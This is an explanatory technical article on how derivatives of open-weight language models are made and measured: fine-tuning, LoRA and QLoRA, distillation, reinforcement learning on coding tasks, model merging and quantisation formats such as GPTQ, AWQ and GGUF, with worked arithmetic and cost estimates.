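# Fine-tuning and quantising released model weights: Code Llama and the derivatives that followed

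## What is released with a model's weights, and what counts as a derivative

A large language model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to calculate its text output from its input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing those weights. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and Moonshot AI's Kimi have all served as base models, or starting points, for derivatives.

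A developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied. Before publishing them, it therefore has reason to consider how soon specialised and smaller versions will appear, who can make them, and what they will be able to do that the base model could not.

### Weights and the files that hold them

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes AI weights as "learned parameters that overlay the model architecture". The architecture specifies how many layers the model has and the order of its operations. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

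Most of what the weights hold comes from pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue text and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it follows instructions unreliably.

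DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores for one model before and after the later stages of training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 87.1% and the finished DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5%. On IF-Eval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about their format, the score rose from 58.6% to 86.1%. The pretrained model already had the knowledge, and the later training mostly taught it to do what the user asked.

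The main place to download open weights is the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. It holds more than 3 million models and 1 million datasets, by the count in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Each model has a repository, a folder that keeps the earlier versions of its files. The one that DeepSeek set up for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized model of January 2025, contains:

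- eight files of weights, about 65.5 gigabytes in all, and a small index to them
- a configuration file of 664 bytes, which describes the architecture
- tokeniser files of about 7 megabytes, which hold the rules for cutting text into tokens
- a file of default settings for generating text
- a README, which serves as the "model card", and a licence

Nearly the whole download is weights. At two bytes per weight, 65.5 gigabytes holds almost 33 billion of them. Some releases are far larger, such as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

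### Open weights and open source

DeepSeek's folder contains no training data or training code. Someone who downloads it can run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Many people in the field still call such a model open source, as DeepSeek-AI does with Qwen and Llama.

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make those freedoms usable, it also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must describe data they cannot lawfully share, but need not release it. A model can therefore fail to meet the definition because of its data, code or licence terms. The list of materials covered by Moonshot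 AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) includes weights, configuration files, documentation and training code, but not training data.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The share of downloads going to models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Developers can still make derivatives without the original data, since further training needs the weights and some new data. The lack of disclosure matters more for evaluating derivatives, because without the original data an outsider cannot easily tell whether a derivative's skill is new or whether the base model had already seen the test questions.

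### Ways to make a derivative

Six operations account for most derivatives, and people often apply several in a row.

- Continued pretraining is more next-token training, on a large body of text or code from one domain.
- Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually instructions with good answers.
- In reinforcement learning (RL) the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. DeepSeek-AI made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base by RL alone, and its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, went from 15.6% to 77.9%.
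- An adapter is a small set of added weights, trained while the base model's own weights stay fixed. The common kind is called LoRA.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and needs no training.
- A quantised copy stores the weights with fewer bits each, so that the model fits into less memory.

An adapter counts as a derivative even though it leaves the base model's files unchanged, because it runs together with the base and changes the calculations. According to the course page *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), an adapter release usually consists of the added weights and a configuration file, and its documentation should name the exact version of the base. On that page, "merged model" means a single set of weights made by combining an adapter with its base, not a merge of two models.

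Hugging Face has fewer categories. Uploaders can name a base model in the model card and either state how the new model relates to it or let the site infer the relation. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. Continued pretraining and RL have no label of their own, so "finetune" can mean anything from an afternoon of training on a thousand examples to months on a large cluster.

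### Distillation

Distillation is a way of producing training data, and it can overlap with the categories listed above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". DeepSeek-AI's work with R1, its reasoning model, is a well-documented example. The company collected questions, most of them in mathematics and programming, and had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each, with the reasoning spelled out. It kept the answers that were correct and readable, which left about 600,000 examples. It then added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other subjects, partly from the data behind DeepSeek-V3. Finally, it fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on the combined data, without using reinforcement learning.

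The program that trained the student models handled only text and never needed R1's weights. Distillation therefore also works on closed models, because anyone who can put questions to a model and save the replies can build a training set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples, so the set can be small. The method does require a student model that the user can train, and open-weight releases supply those.

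The gain from distillation is clearest when the base model stays the same and only the training method changes. DeepSeek-AI compared two methods on Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on the R1 collection instead. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. The fine-tuned model came close to R1 itself, which scored 79.8% and 65.9%. DeepSeek-AI concludes that distillation, which requires an already trained teacher, is the economical route for small models, but that going further may still take stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

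### Four hard cases

Published counts of derivatives vary widely by source. In August 2026, Alibaba said that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). In its own report that month, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 on the Hub. Both figures may be right, since Alibaba was describing a whole ecosystem and Hugging Face a single site. Here, a derivative means any model made by changing another model's weights, a definition tested below with four cases.

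A quantised copy is a derivative even without new training, because rounding alters the stored numbers and can change the model's answers. Such copies are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which consisted of the base model and 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised copies. Hugging Face advises uploaders to consider putting quantised versions in a separate repository, and each repository counts as another derivative. A model can therefore have many derivatives mainly because it has been adapted to run on different machines, rather than because it has been trained to do new things.

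A product that only calls a model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, is not a derivative. Its makers may write elaborate instructions for the model and connect it to search engines or a code editor, but the weights stay unchanged on someone else's servers. A company that downloads open weights and runs them unaltered has not made a derivative either, though it controls its own copy. Customers usually cannot tell whether the company behind a product uses a model through an API, hosts one itself or has trained one further.

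A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs is a derivative of Qwen alone, because its architecture and starting weights are Qwen's and it contains none of R1's weights. This is the least comfortable of the four classifications, since much of the model's reasoning skill was distilled from R1. Open Thoughts' *OpenThinker-32B* is one such model. Its card lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the base model and mentions R1 only in the description of the training data, so anyone tracing the model's lineage through the base-model field would miss R1's contribution.

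A merge with two parents is a derivative of both. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose card lists both InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. A tally that credits the merge to each parent and then adds up the families will count it twice. Merges also don't fit in a tree that allows only one parent per model, and Laufer and colleagues left them out when they measured how much related models resemble each other. A maker of quantised copies raised another problem in *Add base_model*, a discussion on the Hub. Someone who quantises a merge wants to name the merge as the base, but the merge's own card already uses the `base_model` field for its two parents. The reply was that Hugging Face had chosen to use the one field for everything.

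### How HumanEval measures coding ability

Showing what a derivative can do that its base could not requires running both on the same benchmark. In 2023 the standard benchmark for coding models was HumanEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced it. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, each of which gives a function's name and inputs and describes what it should do. The model writes the function, and a program checks that it passes all the tests for that problem, of which there are 7.7 on average.

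The problems vary a good deal in difficulty. Codex, the model the paper introduced, had a 90% chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, a 17% chance of summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance of decoding a string scrambled in groups of three letters.

The score is called pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 answers per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

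pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over the 164 problems. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of correct answers. A problem with 34 correct answers in 200 thus has a pass@1 of 17%, but a pass@10 of about 85%, so scores with different values of k are not comparable. Pass@1 is the closest to what a programmer meets who asks once and uses the answer.

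Small differences in the score mean little, since one problem is worth 0.6 percentage points. The tests also pass some wrong programs. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to each problem, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. The problems have been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them. DeepSeek-AI, which filtered its training data for overlaps, still warns that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated.

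Codex was itself a derivative, and the first whose improvement was measured on HumanEval. Chen and colleagues took GPT models with up to 12 billion weights and trained them on 100 billion tokens of Python code from GitHub. They called this fine-tuning, but by the definitions above it is continued pretraining. The largest GPT model solved none of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while the Codex model made from it solved 28.8%. Fine-tuning on correct standalone functions, similar in form to the test problems, raised that to 37.7%. Specialisation also compensated for size. A Codex model with 300 million weights scored 13.2%, while GPT-J, a general model twenty times as large, scored 11.4%.

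OpenAI's team was surprised to find that starting from a pretrained GPT gave no better final model than training from scratch, perhaps because there was so much code to learn from. It did make training converge faster. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, so nobody outside the company could save training time by starting from that model.

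## How further training changes the weights, and what it costs

Anyone who starts from released weights does not have to repeat the pretraining. Further training still requires machines with enough memory, and the number of calculations determines how long those machines need.

### One step of full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. For example, to fine-tune a model with 34 billion weights on programming questions with good answers, the training program goes through the examples in small batches and updates all the weights after each batch.

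It starts by running the model on a question and its answer. As in pretraining, the model gives each token of the answer a probability, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. A token to which the model gave a 50% chance contributes 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave 1% contributes 4.6. The program then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These 34 billion numbers form the gradient, g.

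An optimiser turns the gradient into changes to the weights. A common choice is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. For each weight w it keeps two running averages, m for the gradient and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

β₁ and β₂ default to 0.9 and 0.999. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models.

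On the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and every weight moves by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. After that, a weight moves fastest if its gradient keeps the same sign from batch to batch, and hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping. With η at 0.00001, each step is tiny, and fine-tuning adds up many of them.

### Why training needs so much more memory than use

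The optimiser's records take up most of the memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes for each weight in mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps the optimiser's records in 32 bits:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise master copy of the weight, because a 16-bit number often cannot register so small a change
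- 4 bytes for m
- 4 bytes for v

At 16 bytes per weight, training the 34-billion-weight model takes 544 GB of memory. This is eight times the 68 GB needed just to hold the weights at 16 bits.

Researchers still use this count, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), but training can use less memory. *M+Adam* (2026) describes an optimiser that needs 10 bytes per weight with 16-bit master weights, or 9 with 8-bit ones, including the gradient. At 10 bytes, the 34-billion-weight model would need 340 GB.

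Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the program saves during the forward pass for use in the backward pass. They take up more memory as the examples in a batch get longer or more numerous. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, Rajbhandari's team put them at about 60 GB for 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens, against 24 GB for everything in the list above. Saving only some of the activations and recalculating the rest cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but required about a third more computation.

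No GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computation) holds 544 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed splitting the weights, gradients and optimiser records among many GPUs, so that none holds a full copy. With eight 80 GB GPUs, each would hold 68 GB of the total and have 12 GB left for activations. Full fine-tuning of a mid-sized model therefore takes at least one well-equipped server.

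### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this memory by leaving the base model's weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, started from the fact that most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies a list of numbers passing through the model. Full fine-tuning replaces a matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is as large as W. LoRA writes the change as a product of two thin matrices:

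W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is called the rank, and the constant α sets the adapter's strength. The optimiser leaves W fixed and updates only A and B. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like its base.

If W is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, it has 67,108,864 entries. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 8,192 entries each, or 262,144 together, 0.39% as many as W. A reduces the 8,192 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192.

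LoRA's memory saving follows from the list above. Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes for each entry of W, or about 1.07 GB for this one matrix. With LoRA, W takes only 2 bytes per entry, or 134 MB, and the adapter adds about 4 MB with its gradients and optimiser records. If the same ratio held throughout the 34-billion-weight model, the total would drop from 544 GB to about 70 GB, not counting activations. According to Thinking Machines' 2025 analysis *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it.

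Adapters are also small, so they are easy to store and send. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions would take up 354 GB, including the base, instead of 35 TB. A user can add BA to W once and then run the combined model at the base model's speed, or subtract BA to recover the base.

### Why so small a change can be enough

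A rank-1 matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so its rows are all multiples of each other. BA is a sum of r such matrices, so it can change how the model responds to only r independent patterns in the incoming numbers, whereas a full ΔW could respond to all 8,192. LoRA rests on the hypothesis that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a few kinds of change, because the model learned most of what the task requires during pretraining.

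Hu's team tested this on GPT-3 by training it to translate questions into database queries. They put adapters on two matrices in each layer and varied the rank. Accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.5% at rank 64, and 73.8% with full fine-tuning. These differences are smaller than the normal variation in results, which was about half a point. They also compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64. The strongest direction of change was similar in both, but most of the others differed, which suggests that the extra rank mostly held noise.

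The experiment shows that a low-rank change was sufficient for the tasks tested, which is a narrower conclusion than the hypothesis. Full fine-tuning may still change the weights in a different way. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. Hu's team also did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They gave the example of a task in a different language from the pretraining data, where retraining the whole model could well do better.

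Thinking Machines offers a way to estimate when an adapter is too small. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical training text contains around 1 bit per token that the model could not have predicted. An adapter of rank 256 on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 700 million weights, so by this estimate it could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. That is more than enough for most fine-tuning sets but far less than the 100 billion tokens of code used to make Codex. The estimate is crude, since learning a general skill takes less capacity than memorising the examples, but it explains why people use adapters more readily for fine-tuning than for continued pretraining.

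### QLoRA

With LoRA, the fixed base model takes up nearly all of the remaining memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) compresses the base model to 4 bits per weight and trains 16-bit adapters on top. Whenever the calculation reaches a layer, the program expands that layer's weights to 16 bits, uses them and discards the expanded copy. The gradient passes through the compressed weights to reach the adapters, but training changes only the adapters.

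The team estimated that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion weights needs more than 780 GB of memory, or 12 bytes per weight. QLoRA reduced this to less than 48 GB, the capacity of one professional GPU, and training took 24 hours. A 33-billion-weight model trained in under 12 hours on a consumer GPU with 24 GB. The 34-billion-weight model in the example above is only slightly larger, so from 2023 on hobbyists could fine-tune models of its size at home.

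Later measurements show similar memory savings. *FinLoRA* (2024) reported that training an adapter on Llama 3 8B took 30.9 GB with a 16-bit base and 8.3 GB with a 4-bit base. Llama 3 70B needed about 43 GB with a 4-bit base.

The largest open-weight models are now too large for this hardware. Kimi K3's weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, and all of them must be accessible because different tokens use different weights.

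### Counting the calculations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual rule for the amount of computation in training:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The forward pass takes 2N operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the program has to calculate how the loss depends on both the inputs and the weights of each matrix. For a model like Kimi K3, N is the number of weights used for each token.

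An adapter saves only part of this computation. Training still needs the forward pass and the half of the backward pass that carries the gradient through the fixed layers to adapters in earlier layers. LoRA skips only the gradient for W itself. Thinking Machines calculates that an N-by-N matrix then takes 2N² + 6Nr multiply-and-add operations per token instead of 3N². With a width N of 8,192 and a rank r of 16, that is 67% of the operations needed for full fine-tuning.

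The table applies both rules to the 34-billion-weight model. The token counts are round numbers chosen for illustration, except for 100 billion, which matches the count for Codex. The hours are based on an assumed sustained rate of 400 trillion operations a second per GPU.

| Training | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million |
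| Continued pretraining | 100 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 14 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 100 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.5 |

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, continued pretraining would cost about $43,000, full fine-tuning $43 and LoRA $29. The costs differ almost entirely because of the number of tokens used in training. LoRA lets people train on smaller machines, but it does little to shorten training.

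The 6ND rule leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with all the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. In a model with a width of 8,192, this computation equals the rest of the forward pass at about 98,000 tokens. Coding models that read large parts of a software project can reach such lengths, and for them 6ND is too low.

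### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

Reinforcement learning suits programming because a program can score attempts by running the tests that come with the software. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*.

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks, such as bugs in real software projects.
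2. The model makes several attempts at each task. In one attempt it may read files, edit them, run commands and respond to the results over many turns.
3. A checker scores each attempt, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The program compares each score with the others for the same task and updates the weights. Tokens from better attempts become more probable and tokens from worse ones less so.
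5. The updated model makes the next batch of attempts.

One common method, GRPO, makes the comparison in step 4 by subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating the attempts took just as much compute. A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others.

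Developers adapt this scheme. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company that makes the Cursor code editor, describes training a coding model with rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. Cursor drops the division by the standard deviation because it would magnify trivial differences between attempts when all attempts in a group are equally correct.

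Generating attempts usually takes longer than training on them, even though it needs only about 2N operations per token and training needs 6N. Training can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together, but the model has to generate them one after another, and the GPU must load the weights from its memory again for each new token. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of that loading as the main limit. Attempts also differ greatly in length, so GPUs that finish early may wait for the slowest. The model can't simply reuse old attempts, because each update changes what it would generate.

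Generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in the studies that Gholipour and colleagues reviewed. In their own runs, which had shorter answers, it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

Coding tasks with many turns are especially slow because each command's output lengthens the text that the model must process, and generation pauses while each command runs. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, using 32 GPUs for attempts and 8 for updates. Attempts still took 81.8% of the time, about 4.5 times as long as updates, and used 18 times as much GPU time. Increasing the GPUs for attempts from 16 to 24 shortened the attempts by only 10.3%, and the team estimated that even with unlimited GPUs, attempts would take longer than updates.

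Adapters can reduce the memory needed for RL updates, and they should have enough capacity for what a model learns through RL. Thinking Machines estimates that the score for each attempt provides about one bit of information. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each would therefore provide about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. But adapters do not reduce the cost of making the attempts, so RL on coding tasks remains expensive for small teams, unlike fine-tuning.

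### Merging as arithmetic

Once someone has paid for training, others can combine the results almost for free. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a "task vector" as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights: τ = w_tuned − w_base. With several models fine-tuned from the same base, anyone can calculate

w_new = w_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

where each λ sets how strongly one model's changes count. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a version trained on code and 0.48 in one trained on mathematics. The task vectors are +0.06 and −0.02 at that place. With both λs at 1 the merged weight is 0.54, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.52, the plain average of the two fine-tuned models. A negative λ pushes the model away from what it learned and can make it worse at that task on purpose. The whole operation takes a few additions and multiplications per weight.

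Researchers only partly understand why this often works. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that when two task vectors are added to a model, its internal signals are close to the sum of the signals that each vector produces alone. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) found that, in models that handle images and text, merging succeeded when the changes for one task had little effect on inputs from another. Nothing guarantees this for a given pair of models, so people who merge models have to test the result.

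Subtracting the old weights from the new ones can also make a derivative easier to send. During reinforcement learning, Cursor updated all of a model's roughly one trillion weights, and after each step it sent only the differences to the machines generating attempts. The differences compressed to a few gigabytes. The recipient needs a copy of the previous weights to use them.

### What the arithmetic cannot show

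Two training runs with the same N and D use the same amount of compute, even if one improves the model and the other damages it. Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train LLaMA 65B on eight different instruction sets. The untuned model scored 63.4% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Seven of the eight fine-tuned versions scored lower, the worst at 56.7%, and the eighth reached only 63.9%.

That best version, trained on a collection called FLAN v2, scored lowest in a test of chatbot answers graded by GPT-4, at 48% of ChatGPT's score. A version trained on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers reached 99%, although it scored 62.2% on MMLU. The choice of data mattered more than the amount, and the best choice depended on the model's intended use.

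6ND also leaves out the cost of data. Those 9,000 conversations were free to download because other people had already written them. A company that needs examples of work in its own field may have to pay specialists to write them, and RL on coding tasks requires working copies of software projects with reliable tests. Cursor ran its training attempts in isolated virtual machines, each with a full development environment. Its system can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines per cluster.

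The price of a final run also excludes the trial runs and the skill needed to set it up. Dettmers's team trained more than 1,000 models during its research. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so reusing a rate from one method for the other can produce a worse model for the same money. At Cursor's scale, mistakes can be harder to find. When its engineers, who were writing their own low-level GPU code, used a faster, approximate form of division in one part of the calculation, RL training became unstable after roughly a hundred steps.

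## How quantisation shrinks a model

The compression that QLoRA uses for training also lets people run a finished model on a machine without enough memory for the original. Many developers publish weights at 16 bits each, and a program that runs the model needs ready access to all of them. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights by about three quarters.

### Rounding to a grid

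Four bits can represent only 16 different values. The simplest way to fit a weight w into them is to divide it by a scale s and round the result to a whole number:

q = round(w / s)

The file stores the scale, s, and an integer, q, which can range from −8 to 7 with 4 bits. When the model runs, the program uses s × q in place of the original weight, w. The table shows four weights with a scale of 0.1, then the same four after a fifth weight of 7.0 is added.

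| Original weight | q at s = 0.1 | Restored | q at s = 1 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.53 | −5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.0 | – | – | 7 | 7 |

With the scale at 0.1, no weight moves by more than 0.03. To represent 7.0, the scale has to rise to 1, which rounds two of the original weights to zero and −0.53 to −1. Rounding can move a weight by up to half the scale, so one large weight increases the possible error in every weight that shares its scale.

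Quantisation usually divides each matrix into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own block. A 16-bit scale adds 0.125 bits per weight in blocks of 128, and 0.5 bits in blocks of 32. Some formats also store an offset m for each block and restore a weight as s × q + m, where s is the scale and q is the stored integer, as The Kaitchup's *llama.cpp GGUF quantization* explains. The offset helps when the weights in a block are not centred on zero.

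Q4_K, a common 4-bit format, saves space by quantising the scales as well. It groups 256 weights into eight blocks of 32, each with a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and adds two 16-bit numbers that convert these back to their real sizes. The weights take 128 bytes and the rest takes 16, for a total of 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. ZeroEntropy's *GGUF and the K-Quant Family* also gives the total as 144 bytes.

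### GPTQ

Rounding every weight to the nearest grid point keeps each weight close to its original value, but the model's answers depend on the output of whole layers. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, looked for the quantised matrix Ŵ that changes a layer's output least on a sample of real inputs X:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and, after each one, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error. Suppose two weights, 0.14 and 0.23, multiply inputs that are always equal, so only their sum, 0.37, affects the output. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.1 and 0.2, and their sum of 0.3 is 0.07 too low. GPTQ rounds 0.14 to 0.1 and adds the 0.04 difference to the second weight, which becomes 0.27 and rounds to 0.3. The sum is then 0.4, only 0.03 too high, although the second weight has moved further from its original value.

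Real inputs are only partly related. After rounding weight i, GPTQ changes each remaining weight j in the same row by

δⱼ = −(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) · [H⁻¹]ⱼᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where H = 2XXᵀ

The matrix H records how strongly the inputs vary together, and so how much of an error one weight can absorb for another.

An earlier method used the same formula but chose the best order for quantising the weights in each row separately, and had to update H⁻¹ after every weight. Frantar's team found that the order made little difference in large layers. GPTQ therefore quantises the weights in every row in the same order and needs only one update per column. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, that means 8,192 updates instead of 67 million.

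The sample inputs were 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from random web pages. The program loads only a few layers at a time, so it needs much less GPU memory than running the original model would. Quantising OPT-175B, an open-weight model from Meta with 175 billion weights, took 4.2 hours on one 80 GB GPU, or about $13 at $3 per GPU-hour. Plain rounding to 3 bits had left the model useless, but this method's 3-bit version took up 63 GB and ran on one such GPU instead of five.

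### AWQ

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, instead protected the most important weights without adjusting the others to compensate. An error in a weight does more damage if the weight usually multiplies a large input. To test this, the team quantised OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but left 1% of the columns of each matrix at 16 bits. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 10.9 for the original model and 23.5 with every column at 3 bits. Keeping the columns with the largest inputs at 16 bits lowered it to 11.4, while keeping those with the largest weights at 16 bits lowered it only to 22.4.

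Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit numbers in one matrix is inefficient on hardware. AWQ gets a similar effect by multiplying the important weights by a factor before rounding and dividing their inputs by the same factor. In the first example, the weight 0.12 rounded to 0.1. Multiplied by 4, it becomes 0.48, which rounds to 0.5. Dividing the input by 4 makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.125, so the error shrinks from 0.02 to 0.005.

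This works as long as the enlarged weight is not the largest in its block. If it is, the block's scale has to grow and the other weights become less precise. In the team's test, a factor of 2 worked best, and a factor of 4 changed the scale of 21% of blocks. AWQ therefore tries a range of scaling strengths for each layer and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its sample texts too closely and then do worse on other kinds of text, whereas AWQ needs only the average size of each input. Both types of quantisation leave some parts of a model unquantised. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used 4-bit copies of two large models because GPU memory was limited. One was an AWQ copy of DeepSeek-V3, and the other was a copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 that kept the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, at 16 bits.

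### GGUF files and llama.cpp

Many people who run models on their own computers use llama.cpp, a free program that works with or without a GPU. It reads GGUF files. GGUF is a file format, and the weights inside can have any of several dozen number types. According to the specification by ggml, the project behind the software library that llama.cpp uses, a GGUF file contains:

- a header with the format's version and the number of items that follow
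- metadata, such as the architecture, the model's name and its licence
- a list of the model's matrices, with the dimensions, number type and position of each
- the weights themselves

The tokeniser goes into the metadata, so one file can replace a folder like DeepSeek's. Because each matrix has its own number type, whoever makes the file can use more bits for the sensitive ones. The layout also lets the operating system read parts of the file from disk as the program needs them, so a model too large for memory can still run, though slowly.

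Making a GGUF copy takes two commands, according to llama.cpp's *quantize* guide. The first converts the published weights to a 16-bit GGUF file and the second quantises it. The guide strongly recommends running sample text through the model between the two commands to measure which weights matter most. Hugging Face also has a web page that does the conversion for people who do not want to install anything.

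The guide gives these measurements for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Type | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Prompt tokens read per second | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.00 | 14.96 | 923 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 865 | 51 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 822 | 72 |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.38 | 2.23 | 852 | 80 |
| IQ1_S | 2.00 | 1.87 | 859 | 80 |

Quantisation types use more bits per weight on average than their names suggest. Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits because it stores some matrices more precisely than Q4_K does, and the "1-bit" type IQ1_S averages 2 bits.

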